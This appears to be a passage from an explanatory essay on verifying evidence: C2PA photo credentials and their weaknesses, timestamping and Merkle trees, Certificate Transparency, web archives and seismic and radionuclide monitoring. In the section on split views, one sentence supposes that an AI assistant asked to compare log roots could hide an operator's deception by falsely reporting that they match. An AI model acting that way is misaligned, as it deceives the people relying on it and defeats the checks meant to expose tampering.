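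Nikon suspended the service and told customers by email that the certificates issued since the launch "will be invalidated" and that credentials on existing images "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduces the email. Honest photographers lost their proof too, because nothing in the signatures distinguished their pictures from the pug image.

After the suspension, owners who already had a certificate could still sign images with it as long as they didn't connect the camera to Nikon's cloud service. Validators at the time also did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced them to check, they correctly rejected his images.

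In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025. They found that more than six months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither validator reported the revocation.

Stronger protection for the keys has not prevented forgery. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) includes an AI-generated image that validated as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. The app held the highest security rating in C2PA's certification scheme.

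### Weaknesses in the standard, and the coalition's reply

The Nikon flaw affected one product, but Golaszewski and colleagues found faults in the standard itself. They studied versions 2.2 to 2.4, tested several validators and built a mathematical model of the protocol to look for attacks. They argue that any such system needs three security goals beyond the two C2PA claims, and conclude that C2PA meets none of the five.

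| Goal | Does C2PA claim it? | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Validators detect tampering with the credential | Yes | They need not check for revocation, so a stolen key can still sign a false record |
| Validators detect changes to the protected parts of the file | Yes | The same stolen key can sign altered pixels |
| The signer and the validator agree on the time | No | An attacker can replace the timestamp |
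| All validators reach the same verdict | No | One accepts the Nikon forgery and another rejects it |
| Validators detect any change to the file | No | An attacker can change the recorded location |

The location problem arises because the standard lets a camera exclude some bytes from the hash. A photographer can then delete the GPS position without breaking the signature, but someone else can also insert a new one. The researchers inserted a false position into a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, and a certified validator displayed it without a warning. The same method could make a real picture of a burning depot appear to have been taken in another town.

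Someone can replace the timestamp because nothing in the signed data refers to it. An honest timestamp authority stamps only the current time, so the most likely abuse is making an old picture look new.

Credentials can also stop working without any attack. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

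The coalition published its reply to earlier critics in September 2025, seven months before this analysis. It argued that certificates of this type have worked for over 30 years, including in web browsers and PDF files, and that the standard should not be blamed for products that implement it badly. It had set up a certification scheme to deal with such products. It added that a timestamp can keep a credential valid after the certificate expires, and that software can store proof that the certificate was in good standing when the file was signed.

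The answer about expiry is reasonable, and a timestamp added early enough might have saved the Arizona image. The answer about revocation is weaker, because proof that Nikon's certificate was in good standing on the day of signing can't reveal a flaw discovered a week later. C2PA says that the certification scheme requires companies to provide evidence that they comply, while Golaszewski and colleagues say that it relies largely on self-reporting and involves no inspection of source code or of how products behave.

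Many of the faults look repairable. Validators could check for revocation every time, and the hash could cover the whole file. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard, released in January 2026, include some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

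A report from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, is more favourable but sets narrow conditions. In it, Young and colleagues conclude that software can verify a file's origin with high confidence if a secure system, such as a cloud server, signed the manifest and the manifest can be recovered through an invisible watermark. They do not think a conventional offline camera can reach this level of confidence without secure hardware. They suggest that public validators show only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic investigators. They expect that attackers with the resources of a state could defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints.

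### When the signature and the watermark disagree

Some AI image generators add an invisible watermark to everything they produce, so that a detector can later recognise it. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, show that a picture can contain such a watermark and a valid manifest that describes it as ordinary human work. They call this the Integrity Clash. It can go unnoticed because the software that checks manifests does not look for watermarks, and watermark detectors do not check manifests.

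The researchers generated 500 images with an open AI model and added a watermark with a 256-bit message. They signed the images with two manifests. The accurate one identified the AI model as the source. The misleading one described an edit in a photo editor and left out the source-type field, which the standard does not require. Both manifests had valid signatures, and nobody had to steal a key or break any cryptography.

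They repeated the test after compressing the images, cropping them or simulating a screenshot. A simple program that read both the manifest and the watermark classified all 3,500 test images correctly. It counted a watermark as present if it recovered more than 75% of the bits. An unmarked picture that produced 256 random bits would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing that threshold.

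A perfect score was easier to reach here than it would be in practice, because the program was set up to look for a specific watermark and nobody had tried to remove it. Other researchers have removed watermarks with little visible damage to the picture. In an audit that Nemecek and colleagues cite, only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. The experiment also used home-made certificates, so a validator that required the official trust list would not have recognised the signer. Using a genuine account with a certified editing program would avoid this problem.

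Watermark detectors can also label real pictures as fake. In October 2026 Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool.

An attacker could produce the same effect deliberately, in what Young and colleagues call a reversal attack. To discredit a real photograph of the depot fire, the attacker could retouch a patch of sky with an AI tool and circulate the version with the AI label. Young and colleagues recommend that validators show which part of a picture changed, so that viewers can see that the fire is untouched.

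Detectors of AI images can't replace signed photographs, as two pictures of the American senator Mitch McConnell show. In July 2026 a fake photograph of him on life support went viral, and its watermark revealed that it was fake. A few days later his office released a genuine photograph. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) reports that some tools found no trace of AI in the genuine photograph and others gave a low probability that it was AI-generated, but none could prove that it was real. A valid camera credential would have been positive evidence, although the scene could still have been staged or the camera pointed at a screen.

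### Which devices sign, and where the record gets lost

By early 2026 the standard was available on Google's Pixel 10 phones and on some cameras from Leica, Canon, Nikon and Sony, though Nikon had suspended its service. OpenAI and TikTok also use it, and Google Messages began displaying credentials on Android phones in September 2026. The app shows how someone made or edited a file but not whether its content is real (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). Apple has a separate, incompatible system, so photographs and videos of the same event may now come with different kinds of proof.

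A signed photograph often loses its manifest on the way to the reader. An engineer at a North American news organisation described two such losses at a workshop that Schellmann and Kshirsagar helped to organise. The software that received photographs deleted the manifests until the newsroom persuaded the supplier to fix it. The publishing system still removed them because it did not support the standard. Many social media platforms also delete manifests when they distribute a picture. Another long-established news organisation declined to join C2PA because it considered its own name its proof of credibility and thought a second badge might weaken it.

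For now, a missing credential is weak evidence of forgery. A gatekeeper who controls the platforms could keep it weak by deleting manifests from inconvenient pictures, which would look like the millions of ordinary pictures without credentials. Readers could recover the manifests only if a watermark survived and the database storing them was outside the gatekeeper's control.

### What the law requires

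Labelling requirements took effect in both the European Union and California at the start of August 2026 (Maxwell, 2026, *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*). The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect, as far as technically feasible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

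California's AI Transparency Act requires hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, and a public tool for checking them. The state amended the act within weeks. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the amending law, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September. The law rewrote the provenance and detection requirements and extended the act to smaller providers by removing a threshold of one million monthly users.

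The act also covers platforms and the makers of cameras and phones. Young and colleagues, describing the law before the amendment, wrote that large platforms would have to detect, keep and display provenance data from January 2027. Devices made for sale in California from January 2028 would have to offer users the option of adding it. If enforced, the requirement for platforms could end much of the deletion that newsrooms complain about. It might also lead platforms to display older, unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit.

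Neither law requires anyone to sign a genuine photograph. Both mainly apply to companies that sell or host AI systems, and a forger can ignore them by running an open model on a private computer. The laws help people recognise AI images from compliant companies, but an image without an AI label may still be fake.

### Why the most dangerous reporting may arrive unsigned

A record that shows where a picture came from can also show who took it. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people document abuses on video, examined this danger in its July 2026 report on C2PA, *Trustworthy by Design*. The report works through seven scenarios in which credentials could expose people's identities, reveal patterns in their behaviour or help others watch them.

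*How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells the story of a documentary filmmaker who uses C2PA software because her distributors require it. She enters her name, email address and country when she installs it. She later films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to send it anonymously to investigative reporters. The details she entered could identify her, even though she has used no AI.

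Leaving out the photographer's name may not be enough to keep them anonymous. If a camera signs every picture with the same certificate, one photograph published under the owner's name can link the owner to all the others. Apple tries to avoid this by putting the same signature on every finished Reference Image and by not requiring a location. But the pictures must first pass through Apple's servers, so the photographer's anonymity depends on them.

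Some news organisations have responded by giving photographers in hostile places cameras that do not support the standard. As a result, Schellmann and Kshirsagar write, "the most dangerous reporting arrives looking the least verified". The World Privacy Forum, an American research group, warns in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* that a missing credential alone can lower trust in a picture.

How much it should lower trust depends on where the picture comes from. The likelihood ratio for a missing credential is

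P(no credential, if the picture is genuine) / P(no credential, if it is fake).

Suppose that in a peaceful city, 10% of genuine news photographs and 90% of fakes lack a credential. A missing credential then divides the odds that a picture is genuine by nine (0.1/0.9). In a war zone where photographers avoid signing, 95% of genuine pictures might lack one. If the figure for fakes is still 90%, a missing credential barely changes the odds, multiplying them by about 1.06 (0.95/0.9). A platform that applied the peaceful city's rule everywhere would wrongly divide the odds for unsigned war photographs by nine. These percentages are invented, but an automated ranking system could easily make this mistake.

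### Who controls the trust list

According to its *Security Considerations*, C2PA maintains the list of certificate authorities that every validator must recognise, though others may add authorities for their own purposes. It keeps a second list for timestamp authorities. Certificate authorities can join the first list by meeting C2PA's published requirements, and they decide who receives a certificate. That list, the authorities and the makers of validators are therefore all control points. They could also fail for some of the same reasons, since Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are all American companies subject to the same government.

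An adversary could coerce an authority into issuing a certificate in a false name, for example to a government office that wants to pose as a foreign news agency. Coercing any one authority on the trust list may be enough. If each of 20 authorities independently has a 2% chance of giving in, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Although adding independent channels makes it harder for an adversary to capture all of them, adding authorities to a trust list gives the adversary more chances to obtain a false certificate.

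A coercer could also use the system to silence people. It could make an authority revoke a newspaper's certificate or hand over the names behind the certificates it has issued. It could order local phone makers to install a validator whose list includes only approved publishers. Apple's system has fewer parties to pressure, because Apple certifies the sensors, processes the pictures and can revoke them.

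A reader who had saved the newspaper's public key before one of these orders could still check that its photographs came from the newspaper, because the orders don't change the mathematics of the signatures. But an ordinary phone might mark the same photographs as untrusted.

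## Timestamps, public logs and archives that expose later rewriting

A valid signature shows that someone used a particular key, but not when. It also doesn't stop the keeper of a record from replacing it later. Suppose the defence ministry reports on its website on Monday that eleven people died at the depot, then claims on Thursday that it only ever reported three. A reader who saved Monday's page can produce it, but the ministry can call it a fake made on Friday. To settle the dispute, the reader needs proof that doesn't depend on the ministry that the page existed on Monday.

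### Hashes in the newspaper

A service can timestamp documents by keeping a copy of each one and recording when it arrived. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) explains that such a service could read the documents, lose them, or help a client by entering a false date. If clients send only a hash, the service can't read the documents and has little to store, but it can still record a false date.

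Their solution links each timestamp certificate to the one before. Certificate number n contains the time t, the client's identification number id, the hash y of the client's document, and a link

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁)).

Each link includes a hash of the previous link, so every certificate depends on all the requests that came before it. The service can't give a document a future date, because it doesn't know which requests will arrive just before that date. To backdate a document, the service would have to insert it among certificates that other clients already hold, and their hashes would no longer match. A sceptic can check by asking the next client in the chain for its certificate, then the client after that.

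A dishonest service could still prepare a long chain of invented clients and hope that the sceptic gives up. Publishing the latest hash prevents this. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) suggested using newspaper advertisements, which libraries would keep on microfilm. In 1995, Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, began printing a weekly hash in the classified advertisements of The New York Times. Every bit of the printed hash depends on every request since the service started, as one of the two explains in NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future*.

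Anyone who wanted to backdate a document after that would have to replace the newspaper in libraries and homes across the country, or find a false document that matches the printed hash. The legal blog Letters Blogatory points out that an agent with a false file could hack a website to display a matching hash, but could hardly alter a mass-printed newspaper. The newspaper's publisher doesn't need to be honest or understand the number. But the method protects only people who check the hash, and it dates a document only to within a week unless someone also keeps more frequent records.

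Haber and Stornetta also proposed a method in which the document's hash selects k members of a network, as if by lottery, and each signs the hash and the time. This requires no newspaper or central service. If half the members would sign a false date and k is 100, a forger would have to try about 10³⁰ versions of the document before the hash selected only accomplices. The method fails if one party can register as thousands of members, which is another case of the Sybil attack.

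### A Merkle tree with four documents

Printing one hash a week is enough for millions of documents if the service combines them in a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Suppose that four documents about the explosion arrive: the ministry's statement A, a hospital's admissions list B, a video of the smoke C and a seismometer reading D. With H as the hash function and ‖ for joining two values end to end, the service calculates:

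- a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C) and d = H(D)
- ab = H(a ‖ b) and cd = H(c ‖ d)
- root = H(ab ‖ cd)

It publishes only the root. A change to any of the documents would change the root too.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular document is in the tree. The person who filmed C keeps the video and two hashes, d and ab. Anyone can then check it as follows:

1. Hash the video to get c.
2. Join c and d, and hash them to get cd.
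3. Join ab and cd, hash them, and compare the result with the published root.

The checker never sees the other three documents. The number of hashes in the proof is the base-2 logarithm of the number of documents, so it is 2 for four documents, 20 for about a million and 30 for about a billion. At 32 bytes per hash, a proof for one document in a billion takes 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the tree. When only A and B had arrived, the published root was ab. After C and D arrive, the operator publishes a new root and supplies cd. A reader who kept the old root checks that

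H(old root ‖ cd) = new root.

If the operator had meanwhile replaced the ministry's statement, the left half of the tree would no longer be ab, and nobody could find a value of cd that made the equation hold. The reader can therefore detect the rewriting with one saved hash, without having kept the statement.

### Dating a photograph from both sides

A timestamp gives only the latest date at which a document could have been made. Haber and Stornetta stress that it is evidence only against backdating, because anyone can stamp an old photograph today.

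A photograph can be shown to be recent only if it contains something that nobody could have known earlier. Kidnappers photograph hostages with the day's newspaper for this reason. A random number is better, because nobody can guess it in advance. The US standards agency NIST has run a public "beacon" that issues a new one every minute. Someone filming the depot could show the 14:00 number on a second phone in the picture and log the video's hash at 14:10, which would prove that the file dates from those ten minutes.

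The scene may still be older than the file, because someone with an image editor can paste the 14:00 number into last year's photograph within seconds. Ten minutes is also enough time to generate a fake with AI.

The timestamp remains useful because a forger may not yet know what to forge. Haber and Stornetta give the example of a company that stamps all its documents on the day it creates them. By the time anyone learns which documents are incriminating, it is too late to change them. Similarly, if a video stamped at 14:10 shows damage to a particular warehouse and outsiders confirm that damage two days later, a forger would have had to guess by 14:10 which warehouse to show.

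But a forger could stamp eight fakes, one for each warehouse, and later reveal only the right one. A timestamp doesn't show how many other files the same person stamped. One safeguard is a device that logs everything it records in numbered order, so that the seven discarded versions leave visible gaps. Haber and Stornetta suggest a similar daily log for company documents, which would also show whether anyone had destroyed a document. A seismic station could log its readings every hour to make missing data just as obvious.

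### How public logs catch false certificates

The largest working system of this kind protects websites. In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. One let its holder impersonate any Google site. Investigators found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered it. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July but did not tell the public. The false Google certificate came to light in late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of Google's real keys. The intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's records, so nobody could be sure how many false certificates existed. Browsers stopped trusting the company, and it went bankrupt in September.

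Any authority that browsers trusted could certify any website, and the website's owner had no way of finding out. Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency to make such certificates public, and Chrome has required it for new certificates since 2018. It works like this:

1. A certificate authority submits each certificate to at least two public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, traditionally within 24 hours.
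3. The website presents these promises with its certificate, and the browser rejects a certificate that lacks them.
4. The log adds the certificate to a Merkle tree and publishes a signed root.
5. Programs called monitors download the new entries, check that each root is consistent with the last, and search for certificates that a website's owner never requested.

Public logs of website certificates don't prevent a certificate authority from issuing a false certificate, but they make it hard to use one secretly. In 2015 they revealed that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission.

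Public logs are useful only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare offers certificate monitoring to its own customers, yet it did not learn of them until September 2025. A public log of government statements would also need monitors, probably better ones, because software can recognise an unrequested certificate more easily than a false casualty figure.

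### When a log has two histories

A consistency proof protects readers only against changes to the history they have already seen. A dishonest operator can keep two trees, one with the ministry's original statement for foreign readers and one with a revised statement for domestic readers. Inclusion and consistency proofs would pass in both trees. Cryptographers call this a split view. If a foreign reader and a domestic reader compare signed roots for trees of the same size, the roots will differ, and the two signatures will prove that the operator cheated.

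If a share f of readers sees the false tree, a comparison between two random readers exposes it with probability

2f(1 − f).

If a log's operator shows a false tree to half its readers, two random readers who compare roots have a 50% chance of exposing the deception. If only one reader in a thousand sees the false tree, that chance falls to about 0.2%, and a thousand comparisons give an 86% chance of discovery. If the operator deceives a single person, nobody will notice unless that person takes part in a comparison, which a gatekeeper could prevent by blocking the person's messages to outsiders. An AI assistant asked to compare the roots could also hide the deception by falsely reporting that they match.

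Engineers proposed that browsers exchange roots automatically, but this could reveal which websites people visit, and it never became common. Chrome instead asks Google about a small sample of certificates, so its users depend on Google's copy of the logs. Some newer logs use witnesses, which are independent servers that sign a new root only if it is consistent with the last one they signed. If readers require signatures from 10 of 15 witnesses, any two groups of ten share at least five members, so an operator could keep showing different readers conflicting versions of the log only if at least five witnesses broke the rules. This protection is much weaker if one government can give orders to most of the witnesses.

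### Web archives as a society's memory

A hash can prove that a saved page is genuine only if someone saved the page. Web archives do most of this saving. The largest is the Wayback Machine, which belongs to the Internet Archive, a non-profit in San Francisco. It passed a trillion saved pages in October 2025. Its software, called a crawler, requests a page as a browser would, stores the response with the date, and follows the links to find more pages. Anyone can also ask the archive to save a particular page.

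An archived capture of a web page may differ from what readers saw at the time. The website may send the archive's crawler something different from what it sends readers who are logged in or in another country. A replayed page may also combine text captured on Monday with a picture captured on Thursday. In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington showed that attackers could change how some old captures appear in the Wayback Machine without breaking into it, because the replayed pages still loaded material from elsewhere.

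Readers also have to trust the archive. The encrypted connection between the website and the crawler leaves no signature that would prove to outsiders what the website sent. In February 2026, editors of the English-language Wikipedia decided to remove links to another service, archive.today, partly because its operators had altered saved pages. If an archive logged a hash of every capture immediately, later changes would be detectable. The archive could still falsify a capture when making it, so matching captures from separate archives in different countries are much better evidence than a single archive's copy.

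The Internet Archive depends on donations, grants and fees from libraries, and it lost a federal humanities grant in April 2025. In 2023, publishers won a lawsuit over its lending of scanned books, and an appeals court upheld the ruling the following year. Record companies sued it for hundreds of millions of dollars over old recordings and settled in September 2025. Neither case concerned the web archive, but a ruinous judgment could have closed the whole organization, including the web archive.

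Attacks and faults have also interrupted the Wayback Machine. In October 2024 hackers stole the details of 31 million Internet Archive user accounts, and an attack that flooded the archive's servers took the Wayback Machine offline for several days. Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, found that captures of 100 news sites' home pages fell by 87% between the first months of 2025 and the period from mid-May to October. The archive blamed a breakdown in some of its collection projects. National libraries also run web archives, but a cyberattack on the British Library in October 2023 put the UK Web Archive out of service for more than a year.

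Publishers have begun to restrict web archives' access to their sites, mainly because they fear that AI companies will collect their text from the archived copies. In August 2025 Reddit limited the Wayback Machine to archiving Reddit's home page. The New York Times began blocking the archive's crawler at the end of 2025, and the Guardian limited the archive's access to its articles. In January 2026 Nieman Lab counted 241 news sites in nine countries that barred at least one of the archive's crawlers. Most of these sites belonged to the company that owns USA Today.

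Publishers' concern about AI training is understandable, but a publisher that blocks every archive can change an old story with little risk that anyone will prove it. One compromise would be to log a hash of every version of every article. The hashes would give AI companies nothing to train on, but any reader who had saved an article could use them to show that the copy was genuine.

### What broken signatures would do to old evidence

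Someone who learned how to create valid signatures without the private key could sign a new picture as if it came from an old camera and give it any date. Forged and genuine signatures would both pass every check. The Nikon flaw cast doubt on one model's pictures in this way, and a broken signature scheme would cast doubt on pictures from every device that used it.

In 1992, Bayer and colleagues described how to keep a signed document verifiable after its signature scheme is broken. Someone timestamps the document and its signature together while the scheme is still secure. The pair remains good evidence after the break, because only the holder of the key could have produced the signature at that time. The date also remains verifiable if it was fixed by a linked chain or a tree with a published root, because neither needs signatures to fix the date.

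Hash functions can also fail. Haber and Stornetta note that this would be worse for timestamps than for payments, because earlier payments would remain valid but all earlier timestamps would be in doubt. Cryptographers had broken MD4 by 1996, though Bayer and colleagues had written that it and other practical hash functions seemed "reasonably secure". Here too, the solution is to timestamp everything again with a better hash function before the old one fails.

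To do this, the 1991 paper suggested stamping only the old certificate, a mistake that Bayer and colleagues corrected. The certificate identifies the document by its old hash, so anyone who could make a second document with the same hash could attach the certificate to it. Stamping the document and certificate together prevents this, because the new hash covers the document's full text.

Timestamps also require the reliable availability of certain hash values, as Haber and Stornetta state in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*. If every copy of the published roots disappears, there is nothing to check the proofs against.

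### What AI systems found in late 2026

Re-timestamping became more urgent at the end of 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a software update that keeps the same algorithm can't remove them. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the new algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers.

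By that date neither the companies nor any government had named the affected algorithms. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid but would not say whether exploiting it requires a quantum computer. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*, an article for the news site The Record, that the US National Security Agency told operators of sensitive networks to remove several methods, including some widely used to secure websites and sign software. The agency did not say in its guidance that anyone had broken these methods.

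Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gives a stronger hint. It announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use ECDSA P-256, a common kind of elliptic-curve signature. Google mentions increased urgency but no specific weakness. Hurst (2026) calculates in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that about one in four unexpired web certificates was issued under an authority with such a key.

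Most websites will get a replacement certificate at their next renewal, but a photograph taken in 2026 can't be signed again as of the moment it was taken. C2PA allows P-256 signatures, and many Certificate Transparency logs use them to sign their roots. If P-256 turned out to be weak, a forger could produce false camera signatures and false roots. A dishonest log operator caught showing different versions of the log to different readers could also claim that someone else had forged the evidence. But the forger still couldn't alter a document covered by a root that readers had already saved.

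The undisclosed weaknesses are separate from the four papers Anthropic published on 30 November about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. Two weeks of rumours had included false claims that the widely used RSA system had been broken, but the papers contained one new attack and three results that support the security of lattice systems (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

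The attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has. Deployed systems are safe, according to Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), because the attack becomes efficient only for lattices far larger than those in the standards. A panel of cryptographers estimated in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM, the encryption standard, or ML-DSA, the signature standard. The panel expects the attack to improve, though perhaps not enough to threaten the standards. It advises organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography and to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. Archives have reason to combine signature schemes in this way, since a single discovery would then be less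 likely to discredit all their signatures. In July an Anthropic model had already significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), though no production system was affected.

None of these announcements reports a weakness in SHA-256. The post-quantum standards that the companies call unaffected include SLH-DSA, a signature scheme that is built entirely from hash functions and can use SHA-256. This suggests that nobody has found a way to make a new document match an existing SHA-256 hash, which a forger would need to do to backdate a document in a published tree. Quantum computers also threaten hash functions much less than they threaten RSA or elliptic curves.

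Archives and newsrooms could therefore protect their signed pictures now by putting them, with their signatures, into a Merkle tree and publishing the root widely. However, a timestamp protects a signature only if it was made before anyone could forge that kind of signature. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, and other laboratories or intelligence agencies may have found the same weaknesses earlier. Outsiders cannot yet determine the date before which signatures can be trusted.

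### A log preserves lies as well as truths

Hashes, Merkle trees and newspaper advertisements work the same way whether or not a document is accurate, so a log preserves lies as reliably as true statements, and an official-looking proof may even make a lie more convincing. Logs also omit anything that nobody submits. If the ministry logged a false death toll an hour after the explosion, anyone could prove decades later that it had given that figure and when, but they would still need other evidence to find out how many people died.

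## Seismic, radiation and other instruments that detect events at a distance

An exploding depot also leaves evidence that nobody has to submit to a log. Its shock spreads through the ground and its sound through the air, and the wind carries off smoke and any radioactive dust. A government can't stop these at the border, even if it closes roads and websites. An instrument in another country that detects them provides an evidence root that the defence ministry doesn't control. It may show that something exploded, where, when and roughly how powerfully, but it won't show how many people died.

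### How three stations locate an explosion

Explosions and earthquakes send two main kinds of wave through rock. P waves squeeze and stretch the ground along their direction of travel, as sound does in air. S waves shake it from side to side and travel more slowly. In the upper part of the Earth's crust, typical speeds are about 6 km a second for P waves and 3.4 km a second for S waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance:

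distance = gap × (6 × 3.4) / (6 − 3.4) ≈ gap × 8 km.

A station that records a gap of 25 seconds is therefore about 200 km from the source. The source could be anywhere on a circle of that radius around the station. A second station's circle crosses the first at two points, and a third station's circle shows which one is the source.

In practice, the circles rarely meet at a single point, because wave speeds vary with the rock and the source may be deep underground, so software searches for the place, depth and time that best fit the arrival times at all the stations. The 8 km rule works only for nearby events. Waves from more distant events pass through deeper rock, where they travel faster, so seismologists use tables of travel times instead.

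Some stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over an area a few kilometres wide. The order in which a wave reaches the sensors shows its direction, so one array can give a rough location by itself. Arrays also detect weaker signals than a single sensor. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, explains that sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of sensors. Sixteen sensors should detect signals a quarter as strong as the weakest that one sensor can detect, though the gain is smaller in practice.

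To fake a large explosion, a forger would have to insert a matching signal, at the right moment, into the records of stations in many countries, and hiding a real one would require removing its signal from all of them. Both are far beyond a forger's abilities. But only one station may detect a very weak event, and then no other record can contradict a false signal or a mistaken reading.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

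An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground at every station first moves away from the source, and P waves are strong compared with S waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground first moves away from the source in some directions and towards it in others, and the S waves are stronger. Depth also helps distinguish the two, since nobody can bury a bomb 20 km down.

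Seismologists also compare a new event with earlier ones from the same area. In February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event occurred near Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, found that the event's waves looked more like those of past earthquakes in the region than those of past nuclear tests.

Seismic waves alone can't distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size. Detecting radioactive material is the only direct way to tell them apart, although very large explosions are unlikely to be chemical.

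### Estimating the size of North Korea's 2017 test

Magnitude is a logarithmic measure, so one unit more means waves ten times as large. To turn it into explosive yield, seismologists need past explosions of known size. Ringdal, Marshall and Alewine (1992), in a study of Soviet underground tests in what is now Kazakhstan, used the relation

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y,

where m is the magnitude measured from P waves and Y is the yield in kilotons, or thousands of tons of TNT. Solving for the yield gives

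Y = 10^((m − 4.45) / 0.75).

The test ban organisation in Vienna measured North Korea's test of 3 September 2017 at magnitude 6.1, which gives a yield of about 160 kilotons using the relation for the Soviet test site. The US Geological Survey's figure of 6.3 gives about 290 kilotons. The estimate also depends on the rock. The relation fitted to tests in Nevada, where the ground absorbs more of the wave energy, is m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y, which turns 6.1 into about 490 kilotons. North Korea's hard, old rock is a better match for the Soviet site.

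The yield is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three. Even so, the bomb was undoubtedly many times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, which yielded about 15 kilotons.

### The International Monitoring System

The International Monitoring System is the largest network built to detect events that a state may want to hide. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs it from Vienna. According to the CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, the finished network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By February 2026, 307 of these 337 facilities were certified and operating.

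| Technology | Planned stations | What it records | An event it helped to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Waves in the ground | North Korea's six declared nuclear tests |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the ocean | The loss of the Argentine submarine San Juan in 2017 |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air, too low for people to hear | The Chelyabinsk meteor of 2013 |
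| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, gases | The nuclear nature of North Korea's test of February 2013 |

Sound travels so well in the ocean that eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough to cover the world. Two of them picked up a sound from near the San Juan's last known position, thousands of kilometres away, and searchers found the wreck in that area a year later. But the network did not have full hydroacoustic coverage until 2026, according to CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*.

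Radionuclide stations are slower because a typical one pumps air through a filter for a day, lets short-lived natural radioactivity fade for another day, and then measures the filter for a third. After North Korea's 2013 test, 55 days passed before a station in Japan detected radioactive xenon, a gas that seeps through cracks in rock. Underground tests may also release no radioactive material. Defense One's *North Korea Is Testing Not Just Bombs* (2017) notes that instruments have usually, but not always, found traces after North Korean tests, depending on whether the underground cavity leaks or collapses.

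Each station adds a digital signature to its data, and its equipment cabinets have devices that reveal tampering. As with a camera, a valid signature can't show that the sensor was working properly.

Local institutions operate the stations under contract, usually in the country they monitor, so a host government can stop the flow of data. In August 2019 an explosion in northern Russia, during work on a nuclear-powered missile, killed at least five people. Within days, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting. Their operators blamed communication problems, and a Russian official said that sending the data was voluntary. Two of the stations later resumed transmitting and began to send the missing data. Every state that receives the data could see that the stations had stopped, which drew attention to the accident.

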